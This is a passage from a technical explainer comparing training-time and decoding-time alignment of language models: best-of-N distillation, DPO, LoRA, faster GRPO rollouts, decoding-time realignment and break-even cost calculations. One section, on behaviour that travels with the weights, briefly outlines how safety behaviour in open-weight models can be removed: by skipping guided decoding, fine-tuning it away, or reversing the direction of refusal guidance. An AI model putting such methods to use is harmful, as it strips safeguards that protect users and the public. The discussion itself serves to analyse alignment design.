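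$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y \mid x) = \big(F(y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)^N - F(y)^N$$

In the egg example, "Eight minutes" has $F = 0.70$ and a probability of 0.25. Best-of-4 returns it with probability $0.95^4 - 0.70^4$, or 57%. It returns "It depends" 24% of the time and the best answer 19% of the time.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that, apart from a small correction for repeated draws, the best-of-N distribution is the optimal policy for the shared objective when $\beta = 1/(N-1)$ and the reward is the logarithm of the answer's quantile, meaning the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. Moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the median adds 3.9 to this reward, while moving from the median to the top adds 0.7. Best-of-N therefore puts more weight on avoiding bad answers than on finding excellent ones.

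Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, trains on answers that the reference model writes beforehand. For each prompt, the reference model writes $n$ answers, and a reward model picks out the best, $y_w$, and the worst, $y_l$. The loss for $n = 8$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - 18.15\right]^2$$

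The first term makes the best answer more likely. With unlimited data it would be enough on its own, but in the experiments it gave only a marginal improvement. The second term also uses the worst answer, pushing the model to favour the best answer over the worst by 18.15 nats more than the reference model does.

The number 18.15 comes from the best-of-n distribution, so the developer doesn't have to tune it. When individual answers are rare, best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by about $nQ^{n-1}$, where $Q$ is the answer's quantile. The log-ratio between the best answer (quantile $Q_w$) and the worst (quantile $Q_l$) therefore grows by $(n-1)\log(Q_w/Q_l)$. Averaged over random sets of eight answers, this is $7 \times (1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac17)$, or 18.15.

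With the second term alone, the model can widen the gap by making both answers less likely, as long as the worst one falls further. The lost probability moves to other answers, and Gui and colleagues found that these tended to be very long. The first term prevents this by keeping the best answer likely. Gui and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.005, which gives the two terms roughly equal influence.

After a model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained on single-turn dialogues, one sample from it beat one from the reference model about 85% of the time. Best-of-n wins $n/(n+1)$ of such comparisons, or 88.9% for $n = 8$, so the trained model achieved about nine-tenths of best-of-8's gain over 50% with one sample instead of eight.

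The reward model that ranked the training answers also scored the answers in the comparison. The result therefore shows that the model imitates best-of-8 well, but it doesn't show that people would prefer its answers. When asked whether the world is flat or round, the reference model answers that the flat-earth view is the conventional theory. The trained model first answers that the world is "flat to a great extent", then adds that scientists no longer accept this.

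Training took about three hours on three A100s, or nine GPU-hours, not counting the time spent generating the answers. There were eight answers for each of roughly 107,000 training dialogues, or about 850,000 in total. Best-of-8 would generate the same number to serve 107,000 user requests.

Amini and colleagues instead use PPO to minimise the KL divergence from the trained model to the best-of-N distribution. Raising N adds no computation to their training, because N is just a number in the formula. The extra step, estimating $F$ from the reference model's answers, took 10 minutes on one A100 with 32 samples per prompt.

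They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts with N = 100 and used a separate, larger reward model as the judge. Best-of-100 had the highest win rate and average reward at every sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. The distilled model came closest, clearly beating a model trained with ordinary PPO at low temperatures and performing about the same at higher ones.

All three groups treat best-of-N as the standard to match and say they distil it because it is expensive to serve. Amini and colleagues call this cost the main obstacle to replacing fine-tuning with best-of-N. These statements are good evidence that researchers consider the cost a practical problem, although they are based on the number of samples, not on the measured spending of a working service. Distillation doesn't always avoid expensive training, since Amini and colleagues still run PPO. Distillation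 also gives up the flexibility of a frozen model, because changing the reward means distilling again.

### Answers the frozen model almost never gives

Best-of-N can return only answers the frozen model generates. If an answer has probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once in N samples is $1-(1-p)^N$. At $p$ = 1 in 10,000, best-of-16 has a 0.16% chance of generating it, and a 50% chance takes about 6,900 samples. Even when the answer appears, the reward model must score it above the other samples. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that, in several fields with checkable answers, the share of problems with at least one correct sample grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of samples by roughly the same factor.

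Training can do better because what the model learns on one prompt can carry over to others. Suppose a model checks its arithmetic in only 1 of 10,000 answers, and the reward favours answers that do. At that rate, the 307,200 rollouts in Li and colleagues' PPO run would include about 31 such answers. Each update that reinforces checking can make it more likely on other prompts too, since every prompt uses the same weights. With a frozen model, the chance starts again at 1 in 10,000 on each new prompt.

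Training can also build up to a rare answer in stages. Suppose a good answer needs two unusual choices, each with a probability of 1%, and the reward gives partial credit for making one. Only 1 answer in 10,000 makes both choices, but 72% of GRPO groups of 64 include an answer that makes at least one. If training raises the probability of the first choice to 50%, then 1 answer in 200 makes both, and 27% of groups include such an answer.

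Sessa and colleagues' iterative version of BOND repeats the selection in a similar way. It trains the model to imitate best-of-2, then to imitate best-of-2 from the improved model, and so on. In theory, $M$ rounds are equivalent to best-of-$2^M$ from the original model. If the answer with probability 1 in 10,000 is the highest-scoring one, its probability grows as follows:

| Rounds of best-of-2 | Equivalent N | Probability of the rare answer |
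|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.16% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.7% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 56% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 99.9% |

Real training won't follow this table exactly, because the table assumes that the model imitates its target perfectly in every round. A run can't double the probability of an answer that never appears in its samples unless it learns from similar answers. But Sessa and colleagues saw the general pattern in their summarisation experiments. With a fixed N, the reward levelled off, sooner for smaller N, while the iterative version kept improving. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) makes the related point that one round of distillation can make a model at most as good as best-of-N sampling from the starting model.

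Without partial credit, training faces much the same difficulty as search. If a model produces a correct answer once in 10,000 samples, a group of 64 includes one only 0.64% of the time. GRPO learns nothing from the remaining groups, because every answer in them gets a reward of zero.

Search can also work in stages. If the two unusual choices fall in different blocks, a blockwise decoder with 16 candidates per block finds each one 15% of the time and both 2.2% of the time, about 14 times as often as best-of-16. However, the reward model must score the first good choice highly before the answer is finished.

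Training can even make some answers harder to find. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) argue in *Compute Aligned Training* that standard training pushes a model towards a narrow set of safe, likely outputs. After standard reinforcement learning, their model solved 8.27% of mathematics problems with one attempt but only 35.80% with 32, which they attribute to a collapse in the variety of its answers. Repeated updates can in principle take a model well beyond what a small search would find, but an actual PPO or GRPO run may mostly raise the probability of answers the model already gave.

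### Behaviour that travels with the weights

A decoding procedure affects a model's outputs only if the software running the model uses it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run with their own software. If a developer relied on reward-guided decoding for safety, a user could remove the protection by sampling from the model in the usual way. This takes no skill and could happen by accident, because the user's software might not support the procedure.

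Training gives every copy the same starting behaviour. In tests by Latif and colleagues, most of OLMo 3's gain in safety came from training on demonstrations. Someone who downloads the resulting Instruct version gets the lower rate of unsafe responses without needing a reward model or special software.

But further fine-tuning can undo this, even by accident. VibeThinker-3B, for example, was trained for reasoning and ended up less safe than the model it started from. Someone who wants to remove the safety behaviour can train for that directly. A user with the weights could also try to steer against it by taking a pair of small models that differ in how readily they refuse and reversing the direction of guidance, as Liu and colleagues did for sentiment.

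Trained safety behaviour therefore stays in place unless someone makes some effort to remove it. This is an advantage over a decoding procedure, which has no effect unless the user applies it. The advantage is much smaller for a closed model, because the company that holds the weights can apply its decoding procedure to every request. The company can also correct a mistake in that procedure for all its users at once, whereas a developer can't retrain copies that people have already downloaded.

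### What developers do

Google DeepMind used a practical version of BOND to train several open-weight models in 2024, including Gemma 1.1 with 2 and 7 billion parameters. For each prompt, this version draws one answer from the model in training and two from an "anchor", a slowly updated average of its earlier weights. The model learns to imitate the better of the anchor's two answers, and its own answer gets a penalty if it scores below both. Sessa and colleagues describe the aim as using more compute during training to keep the compute needed for inference low. In their tests on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, this version of BOND achieved a better balance of reward and KL divergence than REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method, at any of four settings of $\beta$.

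Developers of more recent models also change the weights. The OLMo 3 models from 2025 were trained with demonstrations, DPO and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, discusses large reinforcement learning runs, the largest of which the company had kept on hold until 28 August. A leading developer therefore still trains its models with reinforcement learning, whether or not the algorithm is PPO or GRPO.

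Developers also spend heavily at inference. They train reasoning models to write out long reasoning before the final answer, which uses more tokens on every request. Ousherovitch and Tewari describe a shift at the frontier towards using more computation at inference, and Takakura and colleagues write that people rarely use an aligned model as it is. They add that inference-time alignment can perform poorly on a small budget if the base model hasn't been suitably trained.

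Large developers have the hardware for training and can spread its cost over a very large number of answers. Their choice to train is good evidence that training makes sense under those conditions, but weaker evidence that it makes sense for a laboratory that has one GPU and needs a few thousand answers.

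## Cheaper training and combined methods

Besides freezing the weights, a developer can reduce the cost of PPO by training without rollouts, updating fewer weights, or speeding up the slowest parts of reinforcement learning. Developers can also combine training with decoding-time steering. Some methods train a model once and then use it to guide its own decoding, while others train a model for the search procedure it will be used with.

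### Training on comparisons directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns alignment into ordinary supervised training. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome sum $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. The Bradley–Terry model needs only that difference. We can therefore replace $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and put the difference straight into the reward model's loss:

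$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big)\big], \qquad g_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $y_w$ and $y_l$ are again the preferred and rejected answers, and $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the log-ratios of their probabilities under the model in training and the reference model. In the egg example at $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy raises "Eight minutes" from 0.25 to 0.39, a log-ratio of 0.44, and lowers "It depends" from 0.70 to 0.40, a log-ratio of −0.56. The difference is 1, which equals the gap between their rewards. Berdoz and colleagues describe the aligned model as a by-product of training a reward model, because the policy now serves as the reward model.

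DPO needs no rollouts, no critic and no separate reward model. The policy and the frozen reference model, with 7 billion parameters each, take 126 GB by the earlier accounting, half of PPO's 252 GB. Training on a token takes 8 operations per parameter, 6 for the update and 2 for the reference model. A pair of 500-token answers takes 56 trillion operations, less than the 77 trillion that PPO needs for a single answer. Because the answers already exist, the GPU can process all their tokens together instead of slowly generating them one at a time.

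But with DPO, the model no longer learns from its own current answers. Suppose training makes "It depends" less likely and some of the lost probability goes to "Until it feels ready", an answer that appears in no comparison. DPO's loss has no term for that answer, whereas PPO would soon sample it, and the reward model could give it a low score. Berdoz and colleagues add that noise in the preference data can mislead DPO, much as errors in the reward model can mislead PPO.

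It's harder to say how much quality is lost as a result. A fair test would start PPO and DPO from the same model, give them the same comparisons and put similar effort into tuning each. The OLMo 3 releases that Latif and colleagues tested don't provide such a test, because the stages used different data. But OLMo's developers added reinforcement learning after DPO, so they evidently didn't regard DPO as a complete substitute.

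### Training fewer weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) works with DPO, PPO or GRPO. It freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction $BA$, so that the layer uses $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 64, $B$ is 4,096 by 64 and $A$ is 64 by 4,096, which makes about 524,000 trained weights, or 3% as many.

In a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers of that width, putting such adapters on three matrices per layer gives 50 million trained weights, which need 0.8 GB at 16 bytes each. The frozen weights need another 14 GB. Switching the adapters off restores the reference model, so training no longer needs a separate copy of it.

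| Gigabytes for the models, 7 billion parameters each | All weights trained | Adapters trained |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 252 | 44 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 140 | 29 |
| DPO | 126 | 15 |

Like the earlier figures, these leave out intermediate results, but the gap between 252 and 44 GB still weakens much of the argument based on limited hardware. GRPO with adapters needs about as much memory for its models as reward-guided decoding does with a policy and a reward model of the same size. Each set of adapters takes up only about 0.1 GB, so a developer can keep a separate set for each purpose. After training, a developer can add $BA$ to $W$ permanently, and the model then runs at its original speed.

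LoRA saves much less arithmetic. The backward pass still runs through every layer, but it can skip the gradients of the frozen weights, so an update takes about 4 operations per parameter and token, down from 6. For GRPO, that lowers the total from 14 to 12, but generation takes as long as before.

Whether adapters match full training depends on the settings, and one 2026 study is discouraging. Berdoz and colleagues used DPO to train the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model with adapters and with full training, on six preference datasets. The table gives the average reward of each version's answers under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Different reward models scored the answers for different datasets, so only numbers within a row are comparable.

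| Preference data | Before DPO | DPO with adapters | DPO on all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.58 | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| Argilla | 1.59 | 2.48 | 3.64 |
| OpenRLHF Mixture | 3.59 | 4.54 | 4.91 |
| HH-RLHF | −1.89 | −1.83 | 0.18 |
| Skywork | 7.93 | 8.45 | 11.5 |
| Nectar | 0.72 | 1.45 | 2.46 |

The adapters achieved between 3% and 72% of the gain from full training. Some of the gap may come from the adapter settings, which Berdoz and colleagues did not try to optimize. They put adapters only on the attention layers and report a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and adapters usually need a higher rate than full training does.

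This result also comes from DPO, and reinforcement learning could turn out differently. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per answer, so the 307,200 rollouts in the PPO run of Li and colleagues carried at most 38 kilobytes from the checker, far less than 50 million adapter weights can store. But enough capacity does not guarantee stable training. Santacroce and colleagues got inconsistent results with small sets of added weights, although they had no full PPO run at 7 billion parameters for comparison.

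### Faster rollouts

LoRA doesn't remove the generation bottleneck. Zhang and colleagues address it in FastGRPO with *speculative decoding*. A small draft model predicts several tokens, and the policy checks them all in one pass. The policy accepts a token only if it matches its own output, so a poor draft model wastes time but shouldn't change the answers. When the predictions are good, the GPU produces several tokens each time it reads the policy's weights from memory.

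This helps most when few answers are in progress. With many in progress, the GPU's arithmetic units are already busy, and checking guesses that turn out wrong can slow generation. FastGRPO therefore adjusts the number of guesses as answers finish. It measures how many tokens the GPU can process efficiently in one pass and divides that number among the remaining answers. If the efficient number were 256, the policy would check 8 tokens per answer with 32 answers in progress, and 64 with 4 in progress.

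A fixed draft model gets worse at predicting the policy as training changes it. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the draft model on the policy's new answers in every iteration, which adds 2% to 3% overhead to training. On one set of mathematics problems, this raised the overall training speed-up from 2.01 to 2.52 times.

FastGRPO made training 2.35 to 2.72 times as fast across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of mathematics problems. Part of that gain comes from dropping finished answers, which the baseline does not do. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this change alone made training 1.47 times as fast on average, compared with 2.49 times for FastGRPO. FastGRPO would therefore be about 1.7 times as fast as software that already drops finished answers, which would still cut the cost of a run by about 40%.

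Speeding up generation helps less when generation takes up a smaller share of training time. In Li and colleagues' PPO run, even instant generation would have shortened each step by only 31%.

### Keeping the critic frozen

In that PPO run, training the critic took 26% of the time. Li and colleagues' own method, reward-free policy optimisation, removes this step by reusing a frozen critic from earlier training. The critic predicts the final reward, so its prediction at the last token serves as a score for the whole answer. They convert this score into a reward of 0 or 1 using a correction for answer length and a cut-off, which they fit once on 512 answers marked by a checker. The critic's predictions at earlier tokens still serve as PPO's baseline.

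Each step then takes 421 seconds, down from 582, and 300 steps take 281 GPU-hours, down from 388. Peak reserved memory falls from 32.4 to 23.0 GB per GPU. Average accuracy on four test sets rose from 40.0% to 41.1% after 300 steps, compared with 41.8% for ordinary PPO, although differences this small could easily change with another run.

The name "reward-free" applies only to this last stage, because the critic comes from the 800 earlier PPO steps, in which a checker marked about 563,000 answers. With the 901 GPU-hours for those steps and 38 for validation included, the total falls from 1,327 to 1,220 GPU-hours, a reduction of 8%. Both runs also took their starting policy from those steps, so attributing all of those hours to the new method would be unfair. A developer who already has a suitable critic, or who wants several runs from the same starting point, gets the full 28% reduction.

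A frozen critic can also score unfinished answers, which a checker that looks for a final result can't do. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half of the training answers were cut off. The frozen-critic run took 264 GPU-hours and averaged 47.6% on two validation sets, while PPO with the same limit took 327 and averaged 46.6%. PPO with a limit of 5,120 tokens averaged 48.3% but took 388 GPU-hours. These results come from one 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics.

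### Stopping the backward pass halfway

*Rethinking Local Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes LoPT, a method that reduces the GPU memory needed for the policy update itself. Ordinary training sends gradients back through every layer, so the GPU has to store intermediate results for all of them. LoPT stops the gradients at the middle of the model. The upper half learns from the GRPO loss, and the lower half learns to keep enough information for a small extra network to reconstruct the input.

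On three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, LoPT lowered the memory for GRPO's policy update by 21% to 24% and the update time by 7% to 21%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that also supplied the training data, stayed within 0.4 points of full training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 89.1% with LoPT and 87.6% when the lower half was frozen instead.

LoPT doesn't change generation, so the total time it saves depends on how much of the run is spent on updates. If generation takes 91% of the time, the lowest share Zhang and colleagues measured, a 21% faster update saves under 2% overall. LoPT is therefore more useful for fitting GRPO into limited memory than for making it fast. Shi and colleagues report that it also works with LoRA.

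### Changing the strength of alignment after training

One advantage of a frozen model was that the developer could choose the strength of alignment for each request. A trained model can offer this too. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, introduce DeRa, which mixes the reference model with one aligned model. Suppose a developer has trained the aligned model at a KL coefficient of $\beta$ and wants to know what $\beta/\lambda$ would have given. Substituting the reward formula from DPO into the optimum gives

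$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The reward no longer appears, so the developer needs only the two models. For the egg question, starting from the optimum at $\beta = 1$ and setting $\lambda = 2$ gives the three products 0.23, 0.60 and 0.89. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, which match the earlier row for $\beta = 0.5$.

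DeRa applies this rule to each token by adding $\lambda$ times the aligned model's token scores to $1 - \lambda$ times the reference model's. This is only approximate for longer answers, because it rescales at every token instead of once for the whole answer. To test this approximation, Liu and colleagues trained a summarisation model at $\beta = 0.1$, tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10, and separately retrained models at the corresponding strengths. DeRa and the retrained models generally gave similar results when judged by another language model. The DeRa results suggested that the KL penalty had been too strong, which the retrained models confirmed.

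Very large values of $\lambda$ make the text less coherent. When a user asked a 7-billion-parameter chat model how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at $\lambda = 0$ and a clear warning at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 10$, the warning began to lose coherence.

DeRa still needs one full alignment run, and it doubles the memory and time needed for decoding. Liu and colleagues suggest using DeRa only to find a good strength, then retraining once at that strength. A search over six strengths would then take two training runs instead of six, and the final model would decode at normal speed. They also tried averaging the two models' weights, which avoids the extra decoding memory and time, but performance suffered.

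### Using the trained model as a guide

Alignment-aware decoding (AAD), by Berdoz and colleagues, uses the same two models more aggressively. At each step, it keeps only the tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the most probable one under the DPO-trained model. It then picks the token whose probability DPO has raised by the largest factor.

In the egg example, greedy decoding from the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ would return the worst answer, "It depends". But training multiplied that answer's probability by 0.57, that of "Eight minutes" by 1.55, and that of the best answer by 4.2. All three are plausible enough to pass the filter, so AAD picks the best one. DeRa would make the same choice if $\lambda$ were large enough, but without the filter it could also pick tokens that make no sense in context.

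A GPT-4 judge preferred AAD to greedy decoding from the same DPO-trained model in 71.5% of comparisons for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 75.2% for the 13-billion-parameter one. In a study of a 3-billion-parameter model, 40 human raters preferred AAD to greedy decoding in 58.7% of comparisons. The raters made 502 judgements comparing AAD with four alternatives. If these were split evenly, each result would have a margin of error of about nine points, so the human evidence that AAD improves on greedy decoding is weak.

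The gains from AAD also shrink when DPO has already aligned the model well. AAD beat greedy decoding in 72% of comparisons on the Skywork data when DPO used adapters, but in 61% after full training. Results with PPO-trained models were mixed, and Berdoz and colleagues limit their main claim to models trained on demonstrations and then with DPO, so AAD is a poor choice for a model already trained with PPO.

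AAD takes two passes per token and runs at about half the speed of ordinary decoding on one GPU. Putting each of its two models on its own GPU raises this to about 75% of ordinary speed, but two GPUs that each served the DPO-trained model could handle more than twice as many requests.

A developer can avoid this cost by using AAD to generate training data. Berdoz and colleagues took a model trained on a tenth of the UltraFeedback comparisons and made new pairs, with AAD's answer as the preferred one and an ordinary sample as the rejected one. They then trained the model on these pairs with another round of DPO. With the better of two variants, its greedy answers beat the starting model's 62% of the time. A second round lowered the win rate to 50%, erasing the gain. On another data set, the second round lowered it from 63% to 38%, so the model was worse than the starting model.

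### Training for the search

Distillation trains a model so that one sample is as good as the best of many. Inference-aware training instead trains the model to make good use of the many samples the system will draw. In Compute Aligned Training, Ousherovitch and Tewari do this by changing how much each training example counts.

If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each of N attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - (1-p)^N$. The derivative, $N(1-p)^{N-1}$, measures how much a small rise in $p$ would increase that chance, and the method multiplies GRPO's advantages by it. With 16 attempts, the weight is 13.8 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time and 0.0005 for one it solves half the time. The model will almost certainly solve the second problem at least once in 16 attempts anyway, so training focuses on the harder one.

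For best-of-N with a reward model, an answer's weight is $N P^{N-1}$, where $P$ is the share of answers that score lower. With N = 8, an answer at the median gets a weight of 0.06 and one at the 95th percentile gets 5.6. Ordinary training would keep improving typical answers, even though best-of-8 would rarely return them.

Ousherovitch and Tewari tested the idea in supervised training on competition mathematics, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table gives the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer:

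| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 32 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.8 | 46.3 | 53.7 | 59.8 |
| For 16 attempts | 14.5 | 50.9 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| For 64 attempts | 13.5 | 49.4 | 59.3 | 67.6 |

The model trained for 16 attempts solved as many problems with 32 attempts as the ordinary model did with 64. This halves the compute needed at decoding time for the same coverage, and changing the weights adds no noticeable compute to training. The model's success rate on a single attempt was lower, although the drop is close to the standard error of about 1.6 points.

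These percentages assume there is a way to recognise a correct answer among the samples. Majority voting doesn't need one, because it returns the most common answer, but its gain was smaller. With 16 samples, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 25.9%, with standard errors of about 2 points. Either way, every request still takes many samples, so the method suits a developer who has already decided to use that much compute. A model trained for 64 attempts is a slightly worse choice if the developer later allows only one.

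## When decoding costs less than training overall

Since developers pay for training once and for guided decoding on every answer, the total for decoding usually starts lower but keeps growing. The two totals meet at the *break-even volume*:

$$N^* = \frac{T - D}{e}$$

Here $T$ is the developer's upfront cost of getting a trained model, $D$ is the upfront cost of guided decoding, and $e$ is how much more one guided answer costs than one from the trained model. The numerator is the training cost that decoding avoids.

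If training costs $1,100, a guide costs $100 and each guided answer costs half a cent more, the two approaches cost the same at 200,000 answers. Decoding is cheaper overall only below that volume. If the guide costs as much upfront as the trained model, decoding is never cheaper overall.

*Inference-Time Distillation* (Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of calculation for agents. It keeps a cheap model, GPT-4.1-mini, frozen and adds examples of successful work by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to its prompt. When three samples from the cheap model disagree, Sonnet takes over for that step. On simulated household tasks, collecting 500 examples cost $29.50 and reduced the cost per task from $0.059 to $0.024, so the examples paid for themselves after 843 tasks. On a harder set of tasks with phone apps, they paid for themselves after 207 tasks, but accuracy was 66%, compared with Sonnet's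 83%. Both calculations compare the method with using Sonnet for everything, so they don't show when training would be cheaper. They do show that a method with frozen weights can have a substantial upfront cost.

### Rewards that change

When the reward changes, the model has to be retrained, and the count of answers toward break-even restarts. Suppose the model gives $V$ answers between changes. Over $k$ versions of the reward, training costs $k(T-D)$ more than guided decoding in advance but saves $kVe$ in use. The $k$ cancels, so training is cheaper only if $V$ exceeds the break-even number $N^*$.

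A hospital that needs 500 answers a month, with a break-even volume of 3,500, would break even on training after seven months if its rules never changed. If it revises them every month, each trained model gives only 500 answers before it is replaced, so training never breaks even. The extra cost of guided decoding is then a seventh of the cost of retraining for as long as the monthly revisions continue.

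If only the weight on an existing reward model changes, $D$ is zero, but both routes need a new reward model if the preferences are new. Retraining may cost less than the first run if the developer can start from the previous weights.

### A worked case from summarisation

Rashid and colleagues report enough timings to estimate the break-even volume for a small model. Their PPO run for summarising Reddit posts took 106 minutes (6,360 seconds) on one A100. ARGS takes about 18 seconds more per summary than the PPO-trained model, and FaRMA about 1.8 seconds more. If PPO and the decoding methods need reward models that take equally long to train, and decoding runs on a similar GPU, PPO uses less total GPU time than ARGS after about 350 summaries (6,360/18) and less than FaRMA after about 3,500 (6,360/1.8).

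These break-even volumes are arithmetic on the published times, not results that Rashid and colleagues report. The same arithmetic works for their dialogue task, where PPO took 29 minutes on four A100s, or 6,960 GPU-seconds:

| Method | Extra seconds per answer | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: ARGS | 18 | 350 |
| Summaries: CARDS | 9 | 710 |
| Summaries: FaRMA | 1.8 | 3,500 |
| Dialogue: ARGS | 29 | 240 |
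| Dialogue: CARDS | 22 | 320 |
| Dialogue: FaRMA | 3.6 | 1,900 |
| Dialogue: FaRMA, half-size scorer | 1.2 | 5,800 |

A smaller scorer triples FaRMA's break-even volume on dialogue but also lowers the average reward. The 5,800 figure is very uncertain because it comes from a one-minute difference between times rounded to whole minutes, so any value above about 2,900 would fit. The figure for FaRMA's summaries is firmer because Rashid and colleagues also report its time as 2.99 seconds per summary, which puts break-even between about 3,000 and 4,300.

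A break-even volume is useful only if decoding-time alignment and training give similarly good answers. On summaries, FaRMA and PPO had the same average reward, but ARGS scored lower, so the first 350 ARGS answers cost less partly because they are worse by that measure.

### The cost of training the guide

The assumption that the reward models cost the same to train needs checking, since the guides took a long time to train. The table gives all the training times that Rashid and colleagues report. PARGS is an earlier method from the same group that also trains its reward model on unfinished answers. The policies have about 1 billion parameters for summaries, 2.8 billion for dialogue and 7 billion for UltraFeedback, a more varied set of prompts.

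| Task | What they trained | Minutes | GPUs | GPU-minutes | In A100-minutes, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | ARGS reward model | 90 | 4 A40 | 360 | 173 |
| Summaries | PARGS reward model | 36 | 2 A100 | 72 | 72 |
| Summaries | FaRMA scorer | 70 | 4 A40 | 280 | 134 |
| Summaries | Policy, DPO with adapters | 150 | 1 A40 | 150 | 72 |
| Summaries | Policy, PPO | 106 | 1 A100 | 106 | 106 |
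| Dialogue | ARGS reward model | 129 | 4 A40 | 516 | 248 |
| Dialogue | PARGS reward model | 67 | 2 A100 | 134 | 134 |
| Dialogue | FaRMA scorer | 110 | 4 A40 | 440 | 211 |
| Dialogue | Policy, DPO with adapters | 152 | 1 A40 | 152 | 73 |
| Dialogue | Policy, PPO | 29 | 4 A100 | 116 | 116 |
| UltraFeedback | ARGS reward model | 128 | 4 A100 | 512 | 512 |
| UltraFeedback | FaRMA scorer | 89 | 4 A100 | 356 | 356 |
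| UltraFeedback | Policy, DPO with adapters | 223 | 1 A100 | 223 | 223 |

The last column is a rough conversion that treats one A40-minute as 0.48 A100-minutes, because an A40 has a rated peak of about 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second and an A100 has 312 trillion. Real training seldom reaches either peak, so the true ratio could be quite different. PARGS needs no conversion, because its reward models and the PPO runs both used A100s. On summaries, its reward model took 72 GPU-minutes to train and PPO took 106. On dialogue, the reward model took 134 and PPO took 116. At this scale, training a guide takes about as much GPU time as running PPO.

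PPO also needs a reward model, but its row very probably leaves out the time to train one, since by this conversion the ARGS reward model alone took longer to train than the whole PPO run. A developer starting with only comparisons would therefore need about 279 A100-minutes to train a reward model and run PPO, compared with 173 for ARGS or 134 for FaRMA. FaRMA then saves 145 A100-minutes of training relative to PPO, which raises its break-even volume from 3,500 to about 4,800 summaries.

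If a suitable reward model already exists, ARGS needs no training and its break-even volume is still 350. But FaRMA needs its own scorer, which takes 134 minutes to train, against 106 for PPO, so FaRMA would then use more GPU time from the first answer. This result depends on how A40 time is converted to A100 time. If an A40 did only a third as much work as an A100, the scorer's training would count as 93 minutes, and FaRMA and PPO would start out about even.

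DPO with adapters does better than either. On the same type of GPU, training it for summaries took 150 GPU-minutes, compared with 280 for FaRMA's scorer, and it also took less time on the other two tasks. Its average rewards were close to FaRMA's, and generating its answers takes no extra GPU time, so in these experiments it uses less total GPU time than FaRMA at any volume.

Rashid and colleagues say that PPO and DPO both take more resources to train than their method, FaRMA. DPO did take longer on summaries, at 150 minutes compared with 70 for FaRMA's scorer. But DPO ran on one GPU and FaRMA on four, so DPO used less GPU time in total. Updating every weight with DPO would take more compute than training adapters, which could reverse that result.

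### Batching and larger training runs

The break-even volumes above come from slow decoding software and a very short PPO run. Both make training look cheaper relative to decoding.

If ARGS scored its candidates together and took 3.5 seconds per summary, as estimated earlier, its break-even volume would rise from 350 to about 2,800 summaries.

Batching answers for different users would raise the break-even point further. The PPO run took 6,360 seconds for 10,000 rollouts, or 0.64 seconds to generate, score and learn from each one. In the decoding test, the unsteered model needed 1.2 seconds just to write a summary, so the training run evidently used its GPU more efficiently. PPO also had room for improvement, since its settings list a batch size of 1 for the forward passes over rollouts.

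Operation counts show what would happen if both routes used the hardware equally well. With models of equal size, PPO takes 22 operations per parameter for each token of a rollout. Scoring ten candidates with ARGS adds 20 for each token of an answer, and FaRMA adds 2. For 10,000 rollouts, the break-even volumes are

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 22}{20} = 11{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10{,}000 \times 22}{2} = 110{,}000$$

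Both are about 31 times the values from measured times. The values for an efficient service would probably fall between these and the measured ones, because GPUs do fewer operations per second while generating than while training.

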